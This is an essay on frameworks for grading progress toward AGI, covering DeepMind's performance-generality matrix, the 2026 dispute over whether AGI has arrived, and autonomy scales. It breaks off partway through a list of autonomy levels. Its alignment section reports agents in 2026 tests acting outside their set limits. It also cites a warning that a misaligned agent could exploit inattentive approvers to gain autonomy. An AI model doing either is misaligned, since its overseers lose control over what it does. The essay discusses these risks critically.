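# Frameworks for grading progress toward artificial general intelligence

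## What has to be specified before progress toward AGI can be graded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive (non-physical) tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, can do only a specific task, such as filtering spam or recognizing zip codes. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, and forecasts often give a date for its arrival. But people who use the term disagree about what would count as reaching AGI, so a number of researchers have proposed frameworks for grading how far along an AI system is.

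### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article on military technologies by the researcher Mark Gubrud. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human intelligence (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, 2024).

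The term spread from a separate coinage. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, says he did not know of Gubrud's article and dates his suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers it as "2002 or so".

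### Definitions and procedures

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." but provides no test for it. To apply this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work that exist, decide which are economically valuable, choose which humans the system must outperform, measure the performance of both, and decide what fraction counts as "most".

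OpenAI did none of this in its charter, but it did promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Microsoft and OpenAI have also tied terms of their partnership contract to AGI. Without a test for AGI, the parties to such a commitment can disagree in good faith about whether it applies yet.

Operationalization turns a concept into a procedure that yields a grade or a number. Two people who follow the same procedure on the same system should get about the same result, even if they define intelligence differently.

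Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and found several that specify an exact procedure but fail to capture the concept. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange text with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which. Morris and colleagues argue that in practice this test has often measured how easy it is to fool people, and that modern language models pass some versions of it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. The result would be easy to check, but the test covers one narrow kind of success.

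Grading frameworks are meant to capture partial progress toward AGI. Goertzel (2014) also argued that measures of partial progress are more contentious than tests for the end point, such as a robot graduating from university, which may be relatively straightforward.

### The four choices

Every grading framework has to specify which tasks count, whom to compare the system with, how to combine the results, and where one grade ends and the next begins.

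The choice of tasks determines what the grade measures. OpenAI's economic criterion covers anything people pay for, but it is unclear how it would count artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, which may have no well-defined price. Legg and Goertzel's early description of AGI was a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which leaves out physical work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his five tests, so a system would need a robot body to pass all of them.

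In practice the tasks usually come as benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Its construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named for. A reasoning test has poor construct validity if a system repeats answers from its training data, or if the questions depend mostly on reading a blurry diagram.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measures something narrower than AGI, despite its name. A system has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments, without instructions, and work out both the goal and how to reach it. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association that has long promoted AGI research, reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard test software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs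 the benchmark, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The foundation cautioned that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the benchmark covers fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to handle new problems, and leaves out much else. The gap between the two scores also shows that a task's specification has to include what tools and memory the system may use.

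A system's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. Graders therefore compare the system with a human baseline, which is a group of people and their measured scores. They often express the comparison as a percentile, so a system at the 60th percentile does better than 60% of the group. The result depends heavily on who is in the group. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they include only people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree.

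A system's percentile can depend heavily on the comparison group. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 5 can program, and a system writes better programs than the 95 who cannot and than one of the 5 who can. The system is at the 96th percentile of the adults but the 20th percentile of the programmers, so it would pass a 50th-percentile threshold only if compared with all the adults.

A broad test produces many results, and graders must decide whether to report each ability separately, as a cognitive profile, or merge the results into a single grade. Suppose a system scores at the 99th percentile on nine abilities and at the 10th on one. Its average is about the 90th percentile. The system passes under a rule that requires the 90th percentile on most abilities, but fails under one that requires at least the median on every ability. The choice of rule depends on whether strength in one ability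 can make up for weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues expect that often it cannot, since a system with a serious weakness in a single faculty would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage.

The lines between grades are the part of a framework most openly set by convention. Morris and colleagues draw theirs at the 50th and 90th percentiles, among other places. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Goertzel, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, called the human level itself "an arbitrary point". An arbitrary line does little harm in a running record of progress, where readers can still see the underlying scores, but it matters more when crossing it triggers a duty or a payment.

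### Uneven abilities and the disagreement of 2026

For a long time these choices hardly affected anyone's conclusions, because every existing system fell far short of every definition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that this period is over. AI has turned out to be jagged, meaning that its abilities are uneven relative to the human pattern. A system can be far better than people at something they find very hard and worse at something they find easy. AI may therefore meet some definitions years before others. If it had improved evenly, say from mouse to chimpanzee to human level, a system might have met all of them at roughly the same time.

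Two results from November 2026 illustrate how uneven the abilities are. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof working with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the result. A day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct in their communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

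Four days after the release, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark of 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The questions come in families of four close variants, and under a stricter count, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every attempt. The same five models got credit for between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

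These figures probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model in a trial panel had already got wrong. The two results are also not fully comparable. A professional mathematician took part in the proof, whereas the models answered the mug questions alone, and a grader would have to decide whether to grade a model by itself or with an expert's help. Still, models have continued to fail easy questions as their mathematics has improved.

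With abilities this uneven, the date of AGI depends heavily on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which could attempt an open-ended range of tasks even if they did many badly. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. Walsh replied that he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Toner observes that other serious people still put AGI a decade or more away.

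Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, took more care to define AGI before judging whether a model had reached it. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. By that standard, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The weaknesses he still found were no longer simple errors, and several were matters of taste and judgment. That description fits his own trials, in which the model wrote code and built a literature course, better than it fits the picture questions of Kelly and colleagues.

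A different choice of tasks gave a less favorable result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for an employee.

Toner concludes that the term "AGI" has nearly lost its usefulness. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was clear enough when AI was far from all of them, but today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people who say "AGI" may mean quite different things without noticing. She would rather name specific milestones, such as the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", Information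 Age reported.

This argument is stronger against using the term "AGI" without a definition than against grading progress. Morris and colleagues, who also set out six principles for a good definition, try to place the rival definitions on one scale, with Agüera y Arcas's near the bottom, Legg's in the middle and that of OpenAI's charter near the top. The approach works as long as the definitions differ only in how much they demand, but some demand different kinds of things. An AI that learns new skills as efficiently as a person and an AI that does most paid work need not belong on the same scale, and no single scale will settle which of them counts as AGI. A framework can still make the disagreement explicit, as a difference over tasks, baseline, combining rule or threshold.

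The existing frameworks fall into three families. In a levels framework, such as that of Morris and colleagues, graders place a system in a table by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Ability batteries, such as the proposal of Burnell and colleagues and the AGI Score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, measure separate mental abilities, as human intelligence tests do. Graders then report the scores individually or add them up. Universal intelligence, a mathematical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, uses no human baseline. It defines intelligence as the reward a system can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more.

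## Google DeepMind's levels of performance and generality

Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris and including Shane Legg, released their levels framework in November 2023. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They compare it to the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car does. That scale gave people a common vocabulary for cars that drive themselves only some of the time, and the framework is meant to do the same for AI that is partway to AGI.

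### Six principles from nine definitions

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from their review of nine earlier accounts of AGI. Several address weaknesses in particular accounts.

One account was "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could grade a system by this standard. Gubrud's comparison with the human brain had a related problem, because language models have succeeded without learning the way people do. Morris and colleagues therefore hold that a definition should focus on what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person.

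In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI, noting that they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but they do not think it is enough for a model to attempt mathematics if it often gets it wrong. Their second principle is therefore that a definition of AGI has to cover both generality and performance.

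In response to OpenAI's charter, Morris and colleagues propose judging a system by its potential to do most economically valuable work, whether or not it is deployed. If AGI required actually doing that work, a company might have to deploy its system before anyone could say that it qualifies. Laws or public opposition could prevent deployment, so a change in employment law could postpone AGI even if the technology stayed the same.

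The AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can learn to do as broad a range of tasks as a human. Morris and colleagues also emphasize learning. They require AGI to perform cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as acquiring a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. They do not require physical tasks, although being able to do them would make a system more general.

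The other two principles concern measurement. Test tasks should have ecological validity, meaning they resemble things people want done in real life, even if such tasks are harder to score automatically. A definition should also set out several levels on the path to AGI instead of a single end point.

### The performance-generality matrix

The framework is a table with performance relative to people in the rows and generality in the columns. The examples come from Morris and colleagues.

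| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly defined task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
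| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; 2023 language models at short essays and simple coding | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; such a system would be artificial superintelligence |

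Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". Morris and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional", following a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, because they thought the new word described the level better.

A narrow system's level depends on how well it does its own task. AlphaFold is Superhuman because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better on some. Artificial superintelligence might also have abilities no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

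Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and their rating of DALL-E 2 is a loose one. They rate it Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. Under their own rule, they should have compared it with people who have the skill, and it might well have ranked lower among professional illustrators. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate a system's performance in actual use. That is hard to reconcile with their principle of grading systems by their potential, and a grader could defend either Expert or Competent.

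Generality comes in degrees, but the matrix has only two columns, narrow and general, and neither fits a system that can do, for example, all the work of an accounting office and little else. Graders have to decide how wide a system's range must be to count as general. The language models of 2023 appear in both columns, as Competent Narrow AI for the few tasks they did well and as Emerging AGI overall.

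The paper has a separate scale for autonomy, or how much of a task people hand over to a system, and discusses the risks that may come with each performance level.

### How many tasks a system has to pass

A general system's level depends on what "most tasks" means. Suppose a system takes a test of ten equally important tasks and scores at these percentiles among skilled adults: 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 85, 70, 55, 40 and 20. To find its level, a grader sorts the scores from highest to lowest, counts down to the number of tasks required for "most", and uses the score at that position to determine the level.

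| Share of tasks that must pass | Number of tasks | Lowest score that counts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 90 | Expert |
| More than half | 6 | 85 | Competent |
| 80% | 8 | 55 | Competent |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | Emerging |
| All | 10 | 20 | Emerging |

The same system is Expert, Competent or Emerging depending on the share of tasks on which it must reach a level, which Morris and colleagues do not specify. It earns the Expert grade if the required share is half, but not if it is any higher. The Emerging grades assume that even a skilled adult at the 20th percentile performs at least as well as an unskilled person.

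The paper's wording supports more than one reading of how many tasks a system must pass to reach a level. Morris and colleagues define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, and for testing they would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a benchmark. Yet they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". The system in the example is Competent under a majority rule but Emerging under a 90% rule. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Read strictly, that would disqualify a system for very few failures.

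"Levels of AGI" does not specify what share of tasks a system must master to reach a given level of generality, because it treats this as an open research question. It says only that the share is fairly certain to be below 100%, since individual people also fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent.

Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks open because nobody can enumerate everything that a general system might do. They propose a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks under an agreed procedure. It would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity, among other things, and some of its tasks would be open-ended enough to need human judges. They think people from other organizations and disciplines should help choose the tasks. They also leave open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools.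 They suggest that the informative comparison for a self-driving car may be with a driver whose car has modern safety features, since that is the realistic alternative.

A living benchmark improves on a fixed one because developers cannot train a model on tasks that nobody has written yet, and testers can look for weaknesses. Morris and colleagues argue that if a system keeps passing new tasks, its remaining failures will eventually be too specialized or odd to matter in practice. This holds only if the testers search in the right places. In 2026, models that had passed very hard examinations still failed questions about pictures of coffee mugs.

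The drawback is that a system's level can change when the list of tasks does. Suppose testers add two tasks to the example, making twelve, and the system is at the 20th percentile on both. If it must pass half the tasks, its level now depends on its sixth-highest score, which is 85, so it drops from Expert to Competent. If it must pass 80%, its level depends on its tenth-highest score, which is 20, so it drops from Competent to Emerging. The testers could get the same result without finding any new weakness by splitting the system's worst task into three. Levels from different versions of the benchmark would not be comparable unless testers retested the older systems, and whoever controlled the list would have a lot of influence over the result.

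Morris and colleagues did not build such a benchmark. Legg and other DeepMind researchers proposed a test protocol in 2026, but it uses a different human baseline and keeps the results for each ability separate. In September 2026 the AGI Society judged that AGI still had no generally accepted empirical test. People who place a real system in the matrix use their own judgment about both the tasks and the share.

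### Where people have placed real systems

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. They rated the models as only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy, and so as Emerging AGI overall. Toner later described the original ChatGPT similarly, as below human level in most ways but clearly "general" in a way no earlier AI had been. Morris and colleagues wanted developers to publish each new model's levels at different tasks, so that users and policymakers could see where it was weak.

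The September 2025 revision still lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved. This is weak evidence about 2025 models, because Morris and colleagues left the passage dated September 2023 and the example systems unchanged.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* revisited the question in early 2026, when the newest models included Claude Opus 4.6. Todd judged that AI was superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and at expert level on coding tasks of several hours and on scientific questions with known answers. But it was worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, navigating visually, and dealing with people who try to cheat it. It also could not learn from experience for longer than about a week and was poorly calibrated in its confidence. Todd concluded that AI was impressively general but not yet AGI.

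Todd's list gives reasons someone might withhold the Competent grade, but it isn't decisive, because a few weaknesses would block the grade if the required share were 95% and might not if it were 60%. Some of the list is also out of date. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3. This result compares the model with people on a task that requires learning, which is the kind of evidence needed to apply the matrix.

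Most published results don't show how a model ranks against skilled adults. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on another test called AutomationBench. Both scores measure how much of the test the model got right. Astra would be at least Competent on OSWorld 2.0 if the median skilled adult scored 60%, but not if the median were 90%. Without the human scores, a grader cannot place either result in the matrix.

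Legg has since used a simpler scale in public. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a December 2025 interview in which he distinguished minimal AGI, full AGI and artificial superintelligence. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

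Minimal AGI is close to Legg's original description of AGI, and Morris and colleagues considered Competent AGI the best match for that description. But Minimal AGI differs from Competent AGI, because a system could do what most people typically do and still be worse than the median programmer at programming or the median translator at translation.

Brockman was vaguer about the term when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. At the press briefing where he made his remark about "the AGI era", someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, and he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (report quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In another interview, which the AGI Society quotes, he said, "for me personally, I do think we're there."

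Legg disagreed within two weeks. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he said it was too early to declare AGI. He did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, and he kept his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He did not assign Astra a level from the 2023 paper, but if minimal AGI is roughly Competent AGI, his answer implies that Astra was still at the Emerging level.

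He was speaking as Google DeepMind opened an institute to study the effects of AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company considers AGI close. It defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, a stricter standard than median performance on most tasks. DeepMind's staff have therefore used at least two standards for the term. Both Legg and Brockman also work for companies with a commercial interest in how the public sees Astra.

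Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Brockman. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. The "competent" in the title refers to the first of Forrester's own four stages, not to DeepMind's Competent AGI level. Forrester's definition includes no percentile and no comparison with skilled adults.

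The best models of late 2026 would have a good claim to be Competent AGI if that level required competence at most of the tasks people do at a computer. They write, program, translate and solve mathematical problems better than the median person with those skills. If the level required competence at 90 or 95% of those tasks, the models would probably remain at Emerging, since they still have trouble with some visual questions and, in Epoch AI's trials, with the work of an ordinary employee. These ratings are estimates, because nobody has tested skilled adults and these models on the same broad set of tasks.

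### The case that human-level AI is already here

Seven months before the Astra launch, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a comment in *Nature*. The four academics at the University of California San Diego, who work in fields from philosophy to machine learning, argued that language models already have general intelligence by any standard one would apply to a person.

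Chen and colleagues first say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for their university. No person is perfect or knows everything, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. They then set out three tiers of evidence. A system reaches the lowest by holding an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment by other San Diego researchers, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the lower two tiers.

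Someone could accept all of this and still rate the same models as Emerging AGI, because Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, while Morris and colleagues compare it with skilled adults at each task. An adult might read well, plan well and get on with others, but be unable to program, speak Mandarin or interpret an X-ray. Most people would call this person generally intelligent. But on a task list with many such specialties, the same person would fall below the median skilled adult on most tasks, and so would not qualify as Competent.

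The two approaches also treat failures differently. Chen and colleagues accumulate evidence from many successes, as people do when they judge one another, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. In the matrix, an excellent result on one task cannot make up for a poor result on another, because the level depends on the minimum over most tasks. A model that has a gold medal in mathematics but cannot count the mugs in a picture therefore looks strong by Chen and colleagues' method but weak in the matrix.

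Several critics think the comment by Chen and colleagues relies on a shift between two meanings of intelligence. Daniel Story made this point under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues first describe AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They later dismiss the objection that a mind needs a body as biased toward humans, although their own description compares the system with humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that they shift from general intelligence to AGI. The objection is a good one, because an alien that communicated only by radio might be highly intelligent and still unable to do much of what people do.

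Other critics reject judging intelligence by behavior alone. Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. Engineers designed the models to predict the next piece of text, and in his view that mechanism is enough to explain the models' behavior without any appeal to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous, used an old thought experiment about an enormous table that contains a suitable reply to every possible typed input. The table would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would think it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that considering how a system came about and how it works is reasonable, not biased.

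Vannacci's argument proves less than it seems to. We can know that engineers trained a model to predict text without knowing what computations the training produced, and he grants that retracing them is difficult. Natural selection explains how human brains came about in the same general way, and nobody infers from this that people lack intelligence. Maudlin's argument is harder to answer, because it needs only one possible case of good output without intelligence.

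Morris and colleagues avoid the question with their principle about capabilities. If Maudlin's table matched the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, they would grade it an Expert AGI. The grade would accurately describe what people could use the table for, but would not indicate whether it understood anything. The same principle excludes an objection from the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet before it could reason well. The matrix covers how well a system learns new skills, but not how much text its developers used to train it.

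*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, bears more directly on the levels because much of it concerns performance. They argue that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar material, so high scores may not carry over to slightly different conditions. They also cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But a small figure could also result from slow adoption, which Morris and colleagues would not count against a system's potential.

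Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down mathematical results, which they attribute to rapid search and the recombination of existing techniques. They were writing about proofs of relatively obscure problems. Alpöge, working with Claude, has since produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so this part of their argument is now much less convincing.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence about uncertainty has held up better. In an experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same final ratings as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' underlying process is different. A difference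 in process would not matter to a grader who looks only at capabilities, but knowing how far to trust one's own answer is a capability, and Morris and colleagues include it among the metacognitive skills that an AGI benchmark should test. A grader could ask models and skilled adults to state their confidence in each answer, check how often each was right, and enter the result in the matrix like any other task.

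## Levels of autonomy

The performance-generality matrix grades what an AI system can do, but not how much people let it do. One lawyer might have a language model check the spelling in a contract, while another might let the same model draft the contract and send it to the client. Morris and colleagues describe this difference with a second scale, which has six levels of autonomy.

### DeepMind's autonomy scale

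Each level is a way of dividing work between a person and an AI system. For each level, the table also lists which systems, as rated in the matrix, Morris and colleagues think people could successfully use that way.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Systems that unlock it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | None needed | Those that already exist |
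| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Using a search engine or grammar checker | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Having a model summarize documents or write code | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
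| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training with a chess program | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Using AI to advance science, as in protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Mass job loss, widespread ennui, a decline of human exceptionalism |
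| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet unlocked) | Likely: Exceptional AGI, artificial superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

"Expert" is a grade of performance in the matrix, but on the autonomy scale it is the level at which the AI leads the work. A person could therefore use an AGI with Expert performance only as a tool.

Narrow systems generally need higher performance than general ones to make the same level of autonomy possible. Morris and colleagues attribute this to general systems' uneven abilities, since people can give a general system more autonomy on the tasks it does best. The overall rating of a model with uneven abilities is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular task it could take over.

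The risks in the table are examples, without estimates of likelihood. Morris and colleagues also discuss risk by performance level. They expect harm below the Expert level to come mainly from what people do with AI. They expect Expert AGI to displace workers but make fewer mistakes than weaker systems. They associate the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, with the Exceptional and Superhuman levels.

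### Capability and the choice of autonomy

Morris and colleagues write that greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible, but designers and users still choose among them and may prefer less autonomy than the system could handle.

People may prefer a lower level of autonomy even when a higher one is available. If fully self-driving cars become common, people may still want a car with no automation to teach a new driver, hold a licensing exam or enjoy the drive, or when bad weather makes the sensors unreliable. A teacher might likewise ban AI from an essay exam, however well it writes.

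Such scales predate self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Morris and colleagues say that earlier scales measured how much control a designer hands to the computer. Their own levels describe styles of interaction instead, partly because high automation can coexist with high human control. For example, a camera can set its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot and can override both settings.

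An autonomy level describes a particular use of a general AI system, not the system as a whole. Someone might use the same system as a tool for a tax return and as an agent for sorting photographs. This limits the comparison with cars, whose levels cover the single task of driving and indicate who has to watch the road.

The two schemes are also hard to reconcile at the highest level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues would rate a fully self-driving car as Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI, yet their table lists no narrow system that unlocks the Agent level. The example suggests that a system can be fully autonomous at one task without being AGI.

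### The assumption of alignment

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For their top level, Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and consults people when it should. An aligned system does what its users and developers intend.

Having the right aims and judging people's wishes well are separate conditions. An agent could have the right aims but delete something important because it fails to notice that "clear out the old files" is ambiguous. Another might know exactly when its user would object and still go ahead without asking. Better judgment about people's wishes would help the first agent but could make the second more dangerous.

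The assumption also makes Level 5 hard to apply. Morris and colleagues list misalignment as a risk of that level, but a misaligned agent would not fit their description of it. Suppose a company lets such an agent run unsupervised. If Level 5 requires alignment, the scale has no level for this agent, even though it is the most worrying case. Otherwise, the company can reach Level 5 simply by removing supervision. Leaving alignment out of the definition is more useful, because a grader can then record how much autonomy an agent has and ask separately whether it should have that much.

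Whether Level 5 agents exist also depends on how full autonomy is defined. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, repeats an earlier judgment that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if full autonomy requires reliable alignment. But if it requires only that nobody intervenes, such agents already exist, because evaluators leave agents to finish tests alone.

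In 2026, agents acted outside the limits set for them during tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No model had reached the Exceptional level by then. Misalignment can therefore become a practical problem as soon as a company gives an agent enough autonomy, even if the agent is far less capable than the table requires for Level 5.

If a company deploys agents before the two conditions hold, people have to supply the missing judgment. They can restrict what the agents can access, approve important actions and keep a way to stop them. But Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that inattentive users may approve actions they would otherwise have rejected, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy. Capability tests do not establish whether an agent is aligned. When METR (2026)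 evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it examined the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

### Grading by the user's role

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington treat autonomy as a design decision. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. To show that the level can change while capability stays the same, they imagine giving one agent, with a fixed model and set of tools, the same request at every level. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

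1. As an **operator**, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it and can take over at any time.
3. As a **consultant**, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the research. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over.
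4. As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or permission for an important step.
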